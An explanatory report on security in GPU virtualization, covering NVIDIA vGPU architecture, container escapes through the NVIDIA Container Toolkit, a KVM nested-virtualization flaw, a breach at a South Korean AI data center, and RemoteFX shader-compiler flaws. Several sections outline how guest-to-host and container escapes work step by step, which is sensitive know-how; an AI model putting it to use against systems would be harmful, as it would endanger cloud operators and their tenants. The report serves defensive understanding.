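# Guest-to-host vulnerabilities in NVIDIA vGPU and GPU virtualization software

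## How virtual machines share a GPU and what the host must trust

GPU virtualization software lets virtual machines use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most large AI models. NVIDIA's product, vGPU, divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. Part of vGPU runs on the host server with high privileges and handles requests from customers' virtual machines. A mistake in that part can create a guest-to-host vulnerability, which lets code in a virtual machine crash, read, corrupt or control the host.

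A virtual machine, or guest, behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The host is the physical server and its privileged software, including a hypervisor, which creates the guests and keeps them apart so that several customers, or tenants, can share the server without reading each other's data. Di Pietro and Lombardi (2018), in *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security*, date the hardware support for this arrangement to 2005, when Intel and AMD added a privilege level for the hypervisor beneath the one where an operating system normally runs, so the guest's kernel could keep its usual level. They also give the rule of thumb that the attack surface grows in proportion to the hardware functions the host has to supply in software.

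Modern chips have made that software fairly small for the CPU and its memory. Devices are harder because of direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the server's memory without going through the CPU, so the CPU's checks on the guest don't apply. For example, a guest that controls a network card can program it to write the next packet over the hypervisor's own data, unless something blocks the write.

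The IOMMU is hardware that sits between the devices and main memory and limits which memory each device can reach. For each device, the host fills in a table of the memory pages that device may access, and the IOMMU consults this table. The IOMMU also translates the guest's memory addresses into the server's, so the guest can program a device without knowing where its memory is physically located. Intel calls its version VT-d, and AMD calls its version AMD-Vi.

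With an IOMMU in place, a disk or a network card is fairly easy to share. A disk accepts a handful of commands, mostly to read or write numbered blocks, and the host can check each number against the range assigned to the guest. A GPU is harder to share because it runs programs that the guest supplies. It also has its own memory, address translation and, on newer models, an embedded management processor. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the driver on the server allocates the GPU's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory, and enforces the separation between processes. The page tables are stored in the GPU's memory.

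Belkhiri and Dagenais list further obstacles in *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024). GPU designs differ between manufacturers, and closed drivers such as NVIDIA's hinder outside developers. Most GPUs have no built-in mechanism for sharing, so one process can occupy the GPU while others wait. Interrupting a program has more overhead on a GPU than on a CPU because a GPU has more cores and more state to save.

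The driver is also large. In a sample listing in Red Hat's *17.2. Managing NVIDIA vGPU devices*, the main NVIDIA kernel module takes up about 14.3 million bytes, compared with about 33,000 for VFIO, the general Linux framework for assigning devices to guests. Size is only a rough guide to risk, since much of that code never handles a guest's data.

### Four ways to give a guest a GPU

The simplest method is passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives one guest an entire physical GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*, this bypasses the vGPU manager, the host side of NVIDIA's sharing software, and gives the driver inside the guest exclusive access. Very little host code then reads what the guest writes. On a Linux host, that code is mainly VFIO and QEMU, the program that runs each guest and emulates the rest of its hardware. The host relies on the IOMMU to control DMA,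 and the IOMMU's limits matter most with passthrough because the guest can experiment with the whole device. Passthrough also has commercial drawbacks. Belkhiri and Dagenais point out that guests cannot share a GPU and that the provider cannot move a running guest to another server.

vGPU with time slicing keeps the physical GPU under the host's control and gives the guests turns on it. All the vGPUs on a chip share its engines, and each has exclusive use of them while its turn lasts. Memory works differently. Each vGPU receives a fixed portion of the GPU's memory when the host creates it, and keeps that portion until the host destroys it. For the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card, NVIDIA's draft Linux documentation lists ten sizes from 1 to 48 gigabytes (Wang (2025), in *vfio/nvidia-vgpu*, wrote it). The code that reads guest-controlled data is now the vGPU manager, which includes a kernel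 driver and a component called the vGPU plugin, and on newer GPUs the chip's own firmware.

Newer GPUs can enforce more of the separation between guests in hardware. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation, divides the chip into partitions with their own compute units, cache and memory bandwidth, so guests on different partitions run at the same time instead of taking turns. SR-IOV makes a device appear on the PCI bus as one physical function and several virtual functions. The host can assign each virtual function to a different guest, with separate IOMMU rules for each. The two features are independent, so a time-sliced vGPU can also use a virtual function.

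Neither feature removes the vGPU manager. NVIDIA describes MIG-backed and time-sliced vGPUs as two types that the same manager supports, so a guest on a MIG partition still sends its management requests to much the same software. On two Blackwell server cards, guests can also take turns within a single MIG partition. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its vGPU product for AI and other computing credits both types with "strong hardware memory and fault isolation". The further benefits it lists for MIG are mostly about performance: dedicated cache and bandwidth, and less scheduling jitter. Even if accepted in full, the isolation claim covers only the hardware, not bugs in the software that handles guests' messages.

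Unlike passthrough, forwarding gives the guest no direct access to a GPU. A library or driver in the guest collects graphics or compute calls and sends them to the host, where the host's own GPU driver executes them. Belkhiri and Dagenais use the term "API remoting" for interception at the level of programming interfaces, and they note that its wrapper libraries need frequent updates to keep pace with GPU frameworks. Microsoft's Hyper-V can forward at the driver level. According to Microsoft, each virtual machine has a worker process on the host that contains the driver for "paravirtualized" graphics adapters, whose guest drivers use a software interface rather than emulated hardware. Microsoft's older RemoteFX also used forwarding. Of the four methods, forwarding exposes the most host code, because both the worker process and the host's ordinary GPU driver have to interpret what the guest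 sends.

Some designs, such as Intel's open-source GVT-g, fall in between. GVT-g gives each guest a virtual GPU and direct access to some resources, but the guest's work still passes through the host. Belkhiri and Dagenais traced how a guest's request enters a queue, a GVT-g thread forwards it to the host's graphics driver, and the driver sends it to the hardware. NVIDIA, by contrast, chose to keep the host out of the routine work.

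### One request through vGPU

NVIDIA's user guide divides a guest driver's traffic in two. Performance-critical work goes directly to the GPU. Management operations go through a paravirtualized interface to the vGPU manager. A management request takes roughly this path:

1. A program in the guest calls the guest's NVIDIA driver, through CUDA or a graphics library. If the driver only has to submit work over a connection that already exists, it writes straight to its vGPU and the host software takes no part.
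2. For a management operation, such as setting up a new connection, the driver composes an RPC message. RPC stands for remote procedure call: a structured request that identifies a function and supplies its arguments. The driver places the message in a buffer that the other side can also read.
3. The vGPU plugin reads the message, checks it, and either acts on it or turns it into a request to more privileged code.
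4. The host kernel driver allocates GPU memory and other shared resources, and sets up the mappings that go with them.
5. On GPUs that have a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor for managing the chip, the kernel driver passes commands on to the GSP's firmware.
6. The firmware changes the state of the GPU, and the result travels back to the guest.

The guest's owner controls every byte that arrives at step 3, because they can modify NVIDIA's driver or not run it at all. The plugin therefore has to check every length, offset and count in the message.

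Step 5 is well documented in public because NVIDIA is moving parts of its driver into the Linux kernel and has to explain them on the mailing lists. Popple (2025), in *gpu: nova-core: gsp*, describes the link between the host driver and the GSP as a pair of queues in a ring buffer, a block of memory that the writer and reader cycle through. The driver writes a command to one queue and waits for the reply on the other. According to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in NVIDIA's Linux driver manual, the GSP takes over initialization and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the CPU, and the driver uses it by default on any GPU that has one.

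The six steps are a composite, and their order is different on recent GPUs. Wang (2024), an NVIDIA engineer, proposed a vGPU manager for the Linux kernel, which the company had tested on an L40, a data-center card of the Ada generation. One patch in that series, *introduce vGPU host RPC channel* (Wang, 2024), shows that the plugin is now split into a "CPU plugin" on the server and a "GSP plugin" on the GPU. They communicate through shared memory, which holds a control buffer, a response buffer and a message buffer of 4,096 bytes each, 2 megabytes for migration data, and further space for errors and logs.

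To call the GSP plugin, the CPU side copies its parameters into the message buffer, writes the message type into the control buffer and adds one to a sequence number. It then "rings a doorbell" by writing to a hardware register that alerts the GSP. The GSP plugin performs the task, then stores a result code and the sequence number of the call it has finished. The CPU side polls for that number and gives up after 120 seconds. Seven of the fourteen message types concern live migration, the transfer of a running guest to another server.

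All of these messages pass between two trusted components. The patch also gives some evidence of where the guest's own messages go. The response buffer, which only the GSP plugin may write, has one field for the version of the guest's RPC protocol and another for the guest's licence state "as received from guest". The GSP plugin must therefore get this information from the guest before the CPU side does. In this design, it appears that firmware on the GPU is the first trusted code to read a guest's message, and that steps 3 and 5 have partly merged. Moving the plugin off the CPU moves some of the risky parsing from the host's operating system to firmware that manages a GPU shared by several tenants.

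Deployed systems outside Linux also use this split. Broadcom's *Virtual Machine Crashes and is Rebooted by vSphere HA* describes a fault on VMware ESXi 8.0.3 with an NVIDIA L4, another Ada card. The GSP plugin task crashed after signs of memory corruption, and the virtual machine powered off abruptly because the host process that runs it depends on the plugin. Broadcom treats this as a reliability problem and does not mention an attack.

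NVIDIA first put a GSP on its Turing chips, so on older GPUs the driver on the CPU does all the management. The PCI side changed later. According to Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization*, the host creates a "mediated device", a kernel object that represents a slice of the GPU, on top of the physical function on GPUs without SR-IOV, and on top of a virtual function from Ampere on. Cozystack, a platform for building private clouds, instead treats Ada as the dividing line and assigns SR-IOV vGPUs without mediated devices from that generation on.

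| GPU generation, oldest first | GSP on the chip | How a Linux host presents a vGPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal, Volta | No | Mediated device on the physical function |
| Turing | Yes | Mediated device on the physical function |
| Ampere | Yes | Mediated device on a virtual function |
| Ada and later | Yes | Virtual function, on some systems with a mediated device on top |

Some of the disagreement over Ada comes from differences between host operating systems. Ubuntu 24.04, for example, uses a vendor-specific version of VFIO, according to NVIDIA's *vGPUs created with a vendor-specific VFIO framework on Ubuntu*. On Red Hat's KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, the host components are a background service named nvidia-vgpu-mgr and two NVIDIA kernel modules.

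NVIDIA's Linux project should eventually make these arrangements more uniform, but it is at an early stage. *vGPU Upstream Plan* (Wang, 2025) sets out three stages: start the GSP with vGPU enabled, bring up a vGPU, and boot virtual machines. In July 2026, the kernel's maintainers accepted Wang's *gpu: nova-core* patches for the first stage. The patches are part of nova-core, a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Nova-core currently stops the existing product's vGPU manager service from starting on Ubuntu 26.04, which NVIDIA lists as a known issue in vGPU 20.

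Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics subsystem, objected to the 2024 proposal in a reply on *vfio/vgpu_mgr*. He wrote that the GSP firmware's interfaces are not guaranteed to stay stable, so code that used them directly would have to change with each firmware version (Airlie, 2024). This matters for the security of a vGPU host because the driver and firmware have to match, and a fix to one may require replacing both.

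### What an attacker gains from each component

The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for an isolation guarantee to hold. With passthrough, it contains the hypervisor, the IOMMU and the GPU. vGPU adds the plugin, the host kernel driver and the firmware that serves every guest on the card. Some of these additions are more valuable to an attacker than others.

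When the plugin runs as a process on the server, an attacker who controls it has all the rights of that process. These include at least a connection to the host kernel driver, which makes the driver much easier to attack than it is from a guest. They may also include full control of the server, because Linux runs system services as root, the administrator account, unless someone configures them otherwise. An attacker who controls a plugin running as root needs no further step to control the server. The harm an attacker can do therefore depends heavily on how tightly the operator confines the process, which can vary between hypervisors.

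An attacker who controls the host kernel can read and change the memory of every guest on the machine, except where the hardware encrypts that memory. On Linux, no boundary separates the GPU driver from the hypervisor, because KVM is itself a set of kernel modules. VMware's arrangement appears to be similar. Log lines that Broadcom reproduces show NVIDIA's driver code writing to the ESXi kernel's log.

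The GSP is harder to assess. Its firmware manages the chip that holds all the tenants' data, so an attacker who controlled it could probably read or alter other guests' GPU memory, including the weights of their models. Wang's patches start a separate plugin task on the GSP for each new vGPU, so a takeover might be limited to one task. That depends on how well the firmware isolates its tasks, which the patches do not show.

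Lin and colleagues showed one way an attacker could get from the GPU to the server. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighboring rows, to gain read and write access to all of a GPU's memory. They then had the GPU issue DMA writes to data structures that the kernel driver shares with it. The IOMMU permitted those writes because the driver needs the GPU to have access to that memory. The driver trusted the corrupted values and wrote outside its own buffers, which led to a root shell on the server.

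The experiment is limited evidence about cloud guests because it ran on an RTX A6000 with error correction off, started from an ordinary user program, and excluded vGPU and MIG. The researchers also did not take over the GSP. Still, an attacker inside the GSP could plausibly use the last part of their route, from control of GPU memory to control of the kernel. This is a good reason not to assume that an attack on the GPU will stay contained there.

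### Which clouds use which method

The biggest AI instances in public clouds mostly use passthrough. Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) call it the main technique in public clouds today in *MaLV-OS*, and Belkhiri and Dagenais give Google Cloud as an example in an article completed in early 2024. Performance explains much of the preference. Bitchebe and Balmau trained three standard AI workloads on a server with eight V100 GPUs, first directly and then in a virtual machine with passthrough. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 37%, for image segmentation on all eight GPUs, which they attributed to data preparation on the CPU rather than to the GPU.

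GPU utilization in the same measurements ranged from 18% to 62%, which is why providers would like to share GPUs. With passthrough, the customer pays for the idle time. Bitchebe and Balmau quote $32.77 to $40.96 an hour for an AWS instance with eight A100s.

An instance's size is a first clue to how the provider gives it GPU access. Passthrough assigns entire GPUs, so a provider that rents out a quarter of one must be using vGPU, another maker's equivalent, or some form of forwarding. An instance with one or more whole GPUs is weaker evidence of passthrough, because vGPU can also assign whole GPUs to a guest, and a provider may choose it to support live migration.

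How common vGPU is in public clouds is less certain. Bitchebe and Balmau write that its proprietary license has kept it from broad adoption there, but they mention this only in passing, give no count of instances, and are arguing for an open-source alternative. NVIDIA markets the product both to cloud providers and to companies that run their own infrastructure. Version 20 supports VMware vSphere, XenServer, Nutanix AHV, Microsoft's Windows Server and Azure Local, and KVM on several Linux systems, the platforms companies typically use to build private clouds. NVIDIA's suggested uses for time-sliced vGPUs include lighter inference, data preparation, and developing and testing models before a large training run. A flaw in the vGPU plugin is therefore more likely to threaten a company's virtual desktops or a shared inference server than a rented cluster that trains a frontier model.

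## Container escapes, the advice to use virtual machines, and the NHN Cloud breach

Many services that rent out GPU time run customers' code in containers instead of giving each customer a virtual machine, because containers start quickly, use little extra memory and let the provider pack many jobs onto one server. Since 2024, researchers have found serious flaws that let code in a GPU container take over the host, and the usual advice is to run each tenant in a separate virtual machine. A breach at a South Korean AI data center in late 2026 reached some of its hypervisors, but few details are public so far.

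### What a container shares with its host

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host's operating system. The host's kernel limits which files, processes and network connections they can see, and how much memory and CPU time they can use. The container's image, the package it starts from, supplies programs and libraries but no kernel. When a program in a container opens a file, it makes a system call to the same kernel that serves every other container on the server. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a serious enough bug in the code behind one of them can give an attacker control of the kernel and all the other containers.

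A container that uses a GPU also shares the host's NVIDIA driver. The driver consists of a kernel module and a set of libraries that programs load, and their versions must match. Whoever builds an image can't know which version the host will have, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the host's libraries when the container starts. It also adds the device files that let any program in the container send requests directly to the kernel module, which runs with the host kernel's full privileges.

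A virtual machine has its own kernel and its own NVIDIA driver. An attacker who exploits the guest's driver gains control of only the guest, which a customer with administrator rights there already controls. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw in the hypervisor, the devices it emulates or the software that shares the GPU.

| How the tenant gets a GPU | Kernel under the tenant's code | NVIDIA software that handles the tenant's requests | What a flaw in that software can give an attacker |
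|---|---|---|---|
| Container on a shared server | The host's | The host's driver | The server and every container on it |
| Virtual machine with passthrough | The guest's own | The guest's own driver | That guest |
| Virtual machine with vGPU | The guest's own | The guest's own driver and the vGPU manager | That guest, or the host if the flaw is in the manager |

Providers can combine containers and virtual machines by giving each tenant a virtual machine to run containers in. Code that escapes a container is then still inside that tenant's virtual machine.

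### Two escapes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The toolkit runs as root on the host and has to change a container's file system from the outside before the container's own programs start. The container's image may come from an attacker. Wiz, a cloud security company, found two ways to exploit this.

In September 2024, NVIDIA patched CVE-2024-0132, a vulnerability in its container toolkit with a severity score of 9.0. The toolkit checked a location in the container's file system and used it a moment later, and a malicious image could change what the location referred to in between (a time-of-check to time-of-use error). The toolkit then made the host's file system visible inside the container. The container could only read those files, but they included the sockets for the service that starts containers, and an attacker could use that service to get root on the host.

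iThome's *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese technology site, reports that Wiz published the technical details in February 2025, disclosed that the first patch was incomplete, and worked with NVIDIA on a full fix. The remaining hole received its own number, CVE-2025-23359. For some months, an operator who had updated promptly could reasonably but mistakenly believe the problem was gone.

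CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz published in July 2025 as "NVIDIAScape", also scored 9.0 and was simpler. While a container is being set up, the toolkit runs small helper programs called hooks on the host. One hook inherited environment settings from the container's image, including those that control which libraries a program loads. An image could therefore make a root process on the host load the attacker's code. Wiz demonstrated this with a three-line image definition.

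Both flaws were in a helper program, not in the GPU, its firmware or the driver. They were ordinary mistakes in handling untrusted input, and an attacker could exploit them without corrupting any memory. The attacker first had to get a container image onto the host. Any customer can do this on a service that runs customers' own containers on shared GPUs. On a company's private server, an attacker would have to trick an employee into running the image or insert it into the company's software supply chain.

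Wiz put the share of cloud environments affected by the flaws at more than 35% in 2024 and at 37% in 2025. Those figures count environments that contained a vulnerable copy of the toolkit, so they are good evidence that it is widely used. The share in which a stranger could have supplied the container image must be smaller, and Wiz gave no number for it.

### Who recommends virtual machines

Based on these bugs, Wiz advised designers of shared systems to assume that a container escape exists, and to put at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, between tenants rather than rely on containers alone. This would have worked against the toolkit flaws, because if each customer's containers run in that customer's own guest, a malicious image gets root on a machine that the customer already controls.

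This recommendation predates the AI boom. Amazon Web Services engineers wrote in a 2020 paper on Firecracker, a small hypervisor component for short-lived workloads, that the company's Lambda service at first used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer and virtual machines to separate customers. According to the documentation of Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers across many servers, people often recommend "sandboxing" untrusted code. The documentation lists two kinds of sandbox, a virtual machine and a user-space kernel, which is a program that answers most of the container's system calls itself.

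These alternatives don't protect GPU workloads equally well. Google's gVisor, the best-known user-space kernel, can't run a GPU by itself, so it filters the container's GPU requests and passes the permitted ones to the NVIDIA driver on the host. Filtering removes some of the risk, but a tenant can still use permitted requests to reach flaws in that driver.

NVIDIA also supports using virtual machines for isolation, but less strongly. It documents how to run its GPU software for Kubernetes with Kata Containers, a project that places containers inside lightweight virtual machines. It describes the shared kernel of traditional containers as a potential vulnerability and says that a virtual machine's separate kernel provides better isolation. However, NVIDIA presents this setup as an option and does not tell clouds that they must use virtual machines for strangers' workloads. The setup also uses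 passthrough rather than vGPU. Wiz and the Kubernetes project recommend virtualization but don't specify how the virtual machine should access the GPU, which determines how much NVIDIA code on the host a tenant can attack.

### Virtual machine escapes without a GPU

Virtual machines are not perfect barriers even when no GPU is involved. In November 2026, Oren Yomtov and colleagues at the security firm Terra Security published CVE-2026-99312, a flaw in Linux's KVM hypervisor. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), they used the flaw from a rented virtual machine to read about 127 GB of memory on a server at DigitalOcean, a commercial cloud provider. On a shared server, such memory can include data from other customers' virtual machines.

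KVM confines each guest with a nested page table, which translates the guest's memory addresses into real ones. It does for the CPU roughly what the IOMMU does for devices. The processor finds the table through a pointer that KVM keeps for each virtual CPU. The flaw left this pointer aimed at the wrong place, in a sequence that begins with nested virtualization, a feature that lets a guest run a virtual machine of its own:

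1. A reset signal called INIT stops the inner virtual machine.
2. KVM should now restore the outer guest's pointer, but it skips that step. The pointer still refers to a page of memory that the kernel has freed.
3. The kernel reuses the page for something else, and the guest can fill it with entries of its own.
4. The processor treats those entries as the real table. They can name any physical page on the server.

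The attack worked only on servers with AMD processors where the operator had enabled nested virtualization, because the faulty code is in KVM's support for that feature on AMD chips. The attacker also needed root in a guest on the server, which anyone who rents a virtual machine normally has. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD, so they were not vulnerable.

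The researchers mapped the memory on DigitalOcean's server as read-only and did not write to it. To show that writing was possible, they changed 32 bytes in a live page of the host kernel's memory on their own AMD machine, which had no other customers on it. An attacker who can choose what to write there can in principle take over the host. Red Hat's preliminary rating of 5.6 out of 10, with denial of service as the only impact, is therefore hard to accept. The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw at 8.8, and DigitalOcean treated it as critical after confirming that the exploit worked on its hosts.

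A 2022 fix for another nested-virtualization flaw introduced the bug. The fix switched a reset path back to the outer guest's control data but missed the page-table pointer. The mistake remained for almost four years, even though the code is open source and closely read. The KVM maintainers learned of the flaw on October 21 and merged a fix on November 2. Fixed kernels came out on November 17, the day before Terra published. DigitalOcean patched its running servers without any action by customers. VirtFusion, a virtualization vendor, knew of no use outside research, but according to The Hacker News, no guidance exists for detecting a past attempt.

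The flaw also complicates the advice to use virtual machines. A company that rents a virtual machine generally needs nested virtualization to give each of its own users a separate, smaller one inside it. On AMD servers, that feature exposed everyone on the underlying host.

It was the second such case in two months. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes an October flaw that a guest used to read host memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers demonstrated code execution on the host only in the laboratory. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are reason enough for a cloud that isolates tenants with virtual machines to expect an occasional escape. Flaws in GPU-sharing software add to that risk.

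### The breach at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, disclosed on December 6, 2026 that intruders had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter the National AI Data Center, its site in Gwangju. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that the site opened in October 2023 and runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and companies, and that NHN added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs there in August 2026.

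Almost everything public about the breach comes from NHN's own notice, so agreement among news reports is not independent confirmation. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026) gives the version of the notice that the Korean press quoted the next day. In it, NHN confirmed a security breach in which an outsider gained unauthorized access and malware was installed. The company was still investigating the extent of the damage.

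The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. local time on November 29. The attacker used the driver flaw to get into a container. NHN later found malware on some of its hypervisors, and its records showed that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. NHN was still working out on December 8 when the attacker actually got in, according to Antipov (2026), in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи*.

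NHN's response suggests that the intruders had access to more than a GPU server. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), a summary of a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, NHN blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines used in the attack, revoked privileges that it believed had leaked, and disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool. It restored interface access in all its regions on the morning of December 7. NHN also reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and began notifying affected customers individually.

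#### Which flaw the attacker used

NHN has not given a CVE number or a driver version, and accounts of its notice differ on whether there was one flaw or several. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that NHN did not connect the breach to the Container Toolkit, which is separate software from the driver. News reports have mentioned five driver flaws that NVIDIA published on September 30, but Antipov and ThreatRoundup both write that nobody has established a link to the breach.

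The description of how the attacker got in is odd, because a GPU driver does not normally listen for connections from the internet, and an attacker usually needs to run a program on the machine before exploiting one. A driver flaw is therefore better suited to escaping a container than to entering one. Perhaps the attacker was already a customer, or had stolen a customer's account, and used the flaw to move from their own workload into a container that belonged to NHN. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), a reprint from the Chinese news outlet The Paper, describes the target as an internal container environment, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is a guess, and a loosely worded notice would account for the oddity just as well.

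#### How the attacker reached the hypervisors

NHN has not said that the driver flaw got the attacker all the way to the hypervisors, though several headlines give that impression. KBY Technologies compared reports from two outlets that had read the notice. Cyber Security News wrote that NHN did not explain how the attacker moved from the container to the hypervisors, and Cyber Press wrote that its source did not confirm that the attacker crossed an isolation boundary.

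At least two routes fit the known facts. The container may have run directly on a server that also hosted virtual machines, in which case a flaw in the NVIDIA kernel module would have given the attacker control of that server's kernel and, on a KVM host, the hypervisor. Alternatively, the attacker may have found credentials in the container or on its host, used them to log in to the management tool, and installed the malware on the hypervisors as an administrator would. This second route would not involve a flaw in any hypervisor, and the revoked privileges and the compromised tool make it quite plausible. They don't prove it, because an attacker who first took control of a hypervisor could then have stolen the same credentials.

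The accounts of the notice do not mention vGPU. Their use of the words "container" and "hypervisor" doesn't show whether vGPU was involved, since a provider can run containers on bare servers in one part of a data center and virtual machines with passthrough or vGPU in another. On present evidence, the breach is not a known case of a guest-to-host attack. But customers whose software ran in its own virtual machines were still exposed once the attacker controlled the layer underneath, however the attacker got there.

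#### What the customers lost

NHN has confirmed outside traffic from some customers' machines but has not confirmed any leak of personal data. Reports differ on whether the content of services on those machines was exposed. Faisal writes that it "had been exposed", while 东方财富网 says only that it was at risk of exposure. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because traffic to an unknown address doesn't show what data was sent. Personal data is also a narrow measure of harm for an AI data center, since a customer could lose model weights or a private training set without any personal information leaking.

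NHN has not said how many customers the breach affected. The more than 7,200 customers cited in some reports, including well-known ones such as the Bank of Korea, are NHN Cloud's entire customer base. NHN asked customers to search their network logs for two addresses linked to the attack. KBY Technologies warns that a match would not prove theft and that a clean log would not rule out an intrusion through other addresses.

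### CVE-2026-65152, published a day later

On December 7, the day after NHN's notice, NVIDIA published a bulletin about another flaw in its Linux kernel driver, CVE-2026-65152. *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026) explains that the driver checks permissions incorrectly. A local user without administrator rights but with access to the GPU's device interfaces can change memory that is shared with the host and should be read-only. NVIDIA says the possible results include code execution and higher privileges, and scores the flaw at 8.8.

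A GPU container receives access to the device interfaces when it starts, so this flaw could let a tenant gain access to the server from inside a container. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that requires local access can score above 8.4 only if its effects extend beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. If NVIDIA scored this flaw as local, the 8.8 rating means the company expects the damage to extend beyond that boundary.

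The flaw is less alarming for virtual machines. Schock's summary lists the affected products as Linux drivers for the RTX PRO, RTX, Quadro and Tesla lines and guest drivers for virtualized GPUs. A flaw in the guest driver threatens the guest's own kernel, as in the table above. The word "host" may also be misleading here, because GPU programmers often use it for the CPU side of a computer rather than the GPU, even if that computer is a virtual machine.

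No source establishes that this flaw was used in Gwangju, though the timing suggests it might have been. NVIDIA credits the discovery to Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing, and Schock found no information on whether anyone had exploited the flaw. NHN reported applying security patches before NVIDIA's bulletin came out, which is slight evidence against a connection, but it didn't say which patches, and NVIDIA could have supplied a fix privately.

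The fix is in driver versions 580.196.11, 595.112.13 and 620.73.04, or 620.70.10 for Tesla cards on the newest branch. After the new version is installed, the old module keeps running until someone reloads it or restarts the machine. On a shared GPU server, that means stopping every job that uses the driver. DigitalOcean could patch KVM while its customers' workloads kept running, but a provider with hundreds of GPU containers on one driver has to interrupt their work or leave them exposed until the next maintenance window.

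## RemoteFX and guest graphics commands run by the host's GPU driver

RemoteFX vGPU was a Microsoft feature that let virtual machines share a physical GPU by forwarding their graphics commands to the host. In July 2020 Microsoft disabled it on every version of Windows that still had it, because a guest could use it to attack the graphics drivers on the host. Piotr Bania of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found most of the flaws described below.

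The name "vGPU" is confusing because Microsoft and NVIDIA both used it, for products that work very differently. Microsoft used it first, as TechTarget's *RemoteFX vGPU put out to pasture as Microsoft RDP grows up* points out. RemoteFX did not use NVIDIA's vGPU manager.

### From the guest's shader to the host's driver

Microsoft built RemoteFX for virtual desktops, where employees connect remotely to Windows machines in a data center. *RemoteFX for VMs* (Cherry, 2011) describes the first version. The guest had a virtual graphics adapter that its programs treated as an ordinary GPU supporting DirectX 9, a version of Microsoft's graphics interfaces. The adapter passed all rendering work across the VMBus, Hyper-V's communication channel between guests and the host, to a host component that rendered the images and compressed them for the remote connection. The host ran a separate instance of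 this component for each guest, and each instance used the GPU as a local application would.

The forwarded work included shaders, small programs that calculate, for example, the color of each pixel. An application supplies a shader as bytecode, an intermediate form that doesn't depend on the make of GPU. Direct3D, the part of DirectX that handles 3D graphics, passes the bytecode to the GPU maker's driver, which compiles it into instructions for the particular chip. This part of the driver is a library that Windows loads into the process that issues the rendering calls, and it runs on the CPU.

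On an ordinary PC, a bug in that compiler is usually a modest security problem, because a malicious program that feeds the driver a malformed shader can corrupt memory in its own process, which it already controls. Under RemoteFX, a host process called the driver to compile shaders from the guest, so the same bug let a guest corrupt that host process's memory. The IOMMU could not prevent this, because the corruption happened on the CPU during compilation, before the GPU ran the shader.

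### The flaws Talos reached from a guest

Cisco Talos' *Intel IGC64.DLL shader functionality DCL_INDEXABLETEMP code execution vulnerability* (2020) describes a typical case, CVE-2020-1040. A shader can declare an array of temporary registers. Intel's compiler used a number from that declaration to calculate where in memory to write, without checking that the result fell inside its own buffer. Whoever wrote the shader could therefore influence which address the compiler overwrote. Talos listed Hyper-V with RemoteFX among the affected configurations it had tested.

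Talos reported two more flaws in the same Intel file. *Intel IGC64.DLL shader functionality ATOMIC_ADD code execution vulnerability* (Cisco Talos, 2020) describes another out-of-bounds write, CVE-2020-1036. The other flaw, which Talos listed as CVE-2020-1041, was a corrupted pointer. All three CVE numbers are for Microsoft's product, although the faulty code was Intel's.

AMD's driver contained a similar mistake. According to Cisco Talos' *AMD Radeon DirectX 11 Driver atidxx64.dll Shader Functionality MOV REG Code Execution* (2020), a shader could name an output register outside the range it had declared, causing the driver to write to the wrong place in memory (CVE-2020-6100). Talos triggered this from a Hyper-V guest, and the vulnerable code ran in the host process rdvgm.exe. The CVE Program's *CVE-2020-6102* (2020) records a second out-of-bounds write in the same driver, reached in the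 same way.

Talos got the driver's faulty code to run on the host but did not show an attacker's own code running there. The crash logs in the Intel and AMD reports come from a small test program that Talos ran locally, not from rdvgm.exe. An attacker would still have had to turn a bad memory write into control of the process, and the process's privileges would then have determined how much of the host the attacker could control. Taking control of the process is plausible because the attacker has some influence over the address. Talos scored the flaws at 8.5 out of 10.

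The 2020 reports also cite two 2018 Talos reports as earlier demonstrations of a guest-to-host escape, but neither demonstrates one. Cisco Talos' *Intel Unified Shader Compiler for Intel Graphics Accelerator Pointer Corruption* (2018) states that whether an attacker could achieve code execution "is unclear, but cannot be excluded entirely". Cisco Talos' *Intel Unified Shader Compiler for Intel Graphics Accelerator Remote Denial Of Service* (2018) describes a crash of the host process that ran the guest.

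| CVE | Host driver | Guest used | What Talos reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-6251, CVE-2018-6253 | NVIDIA Direct3D driver | VMware | Heap corruption; a crash from unlimited recursion |
| CVE-2018-12152, CVE-2018-12153 | Intel shader compiler | VMware Workstation 14 | A corrupted pointer; a crash |
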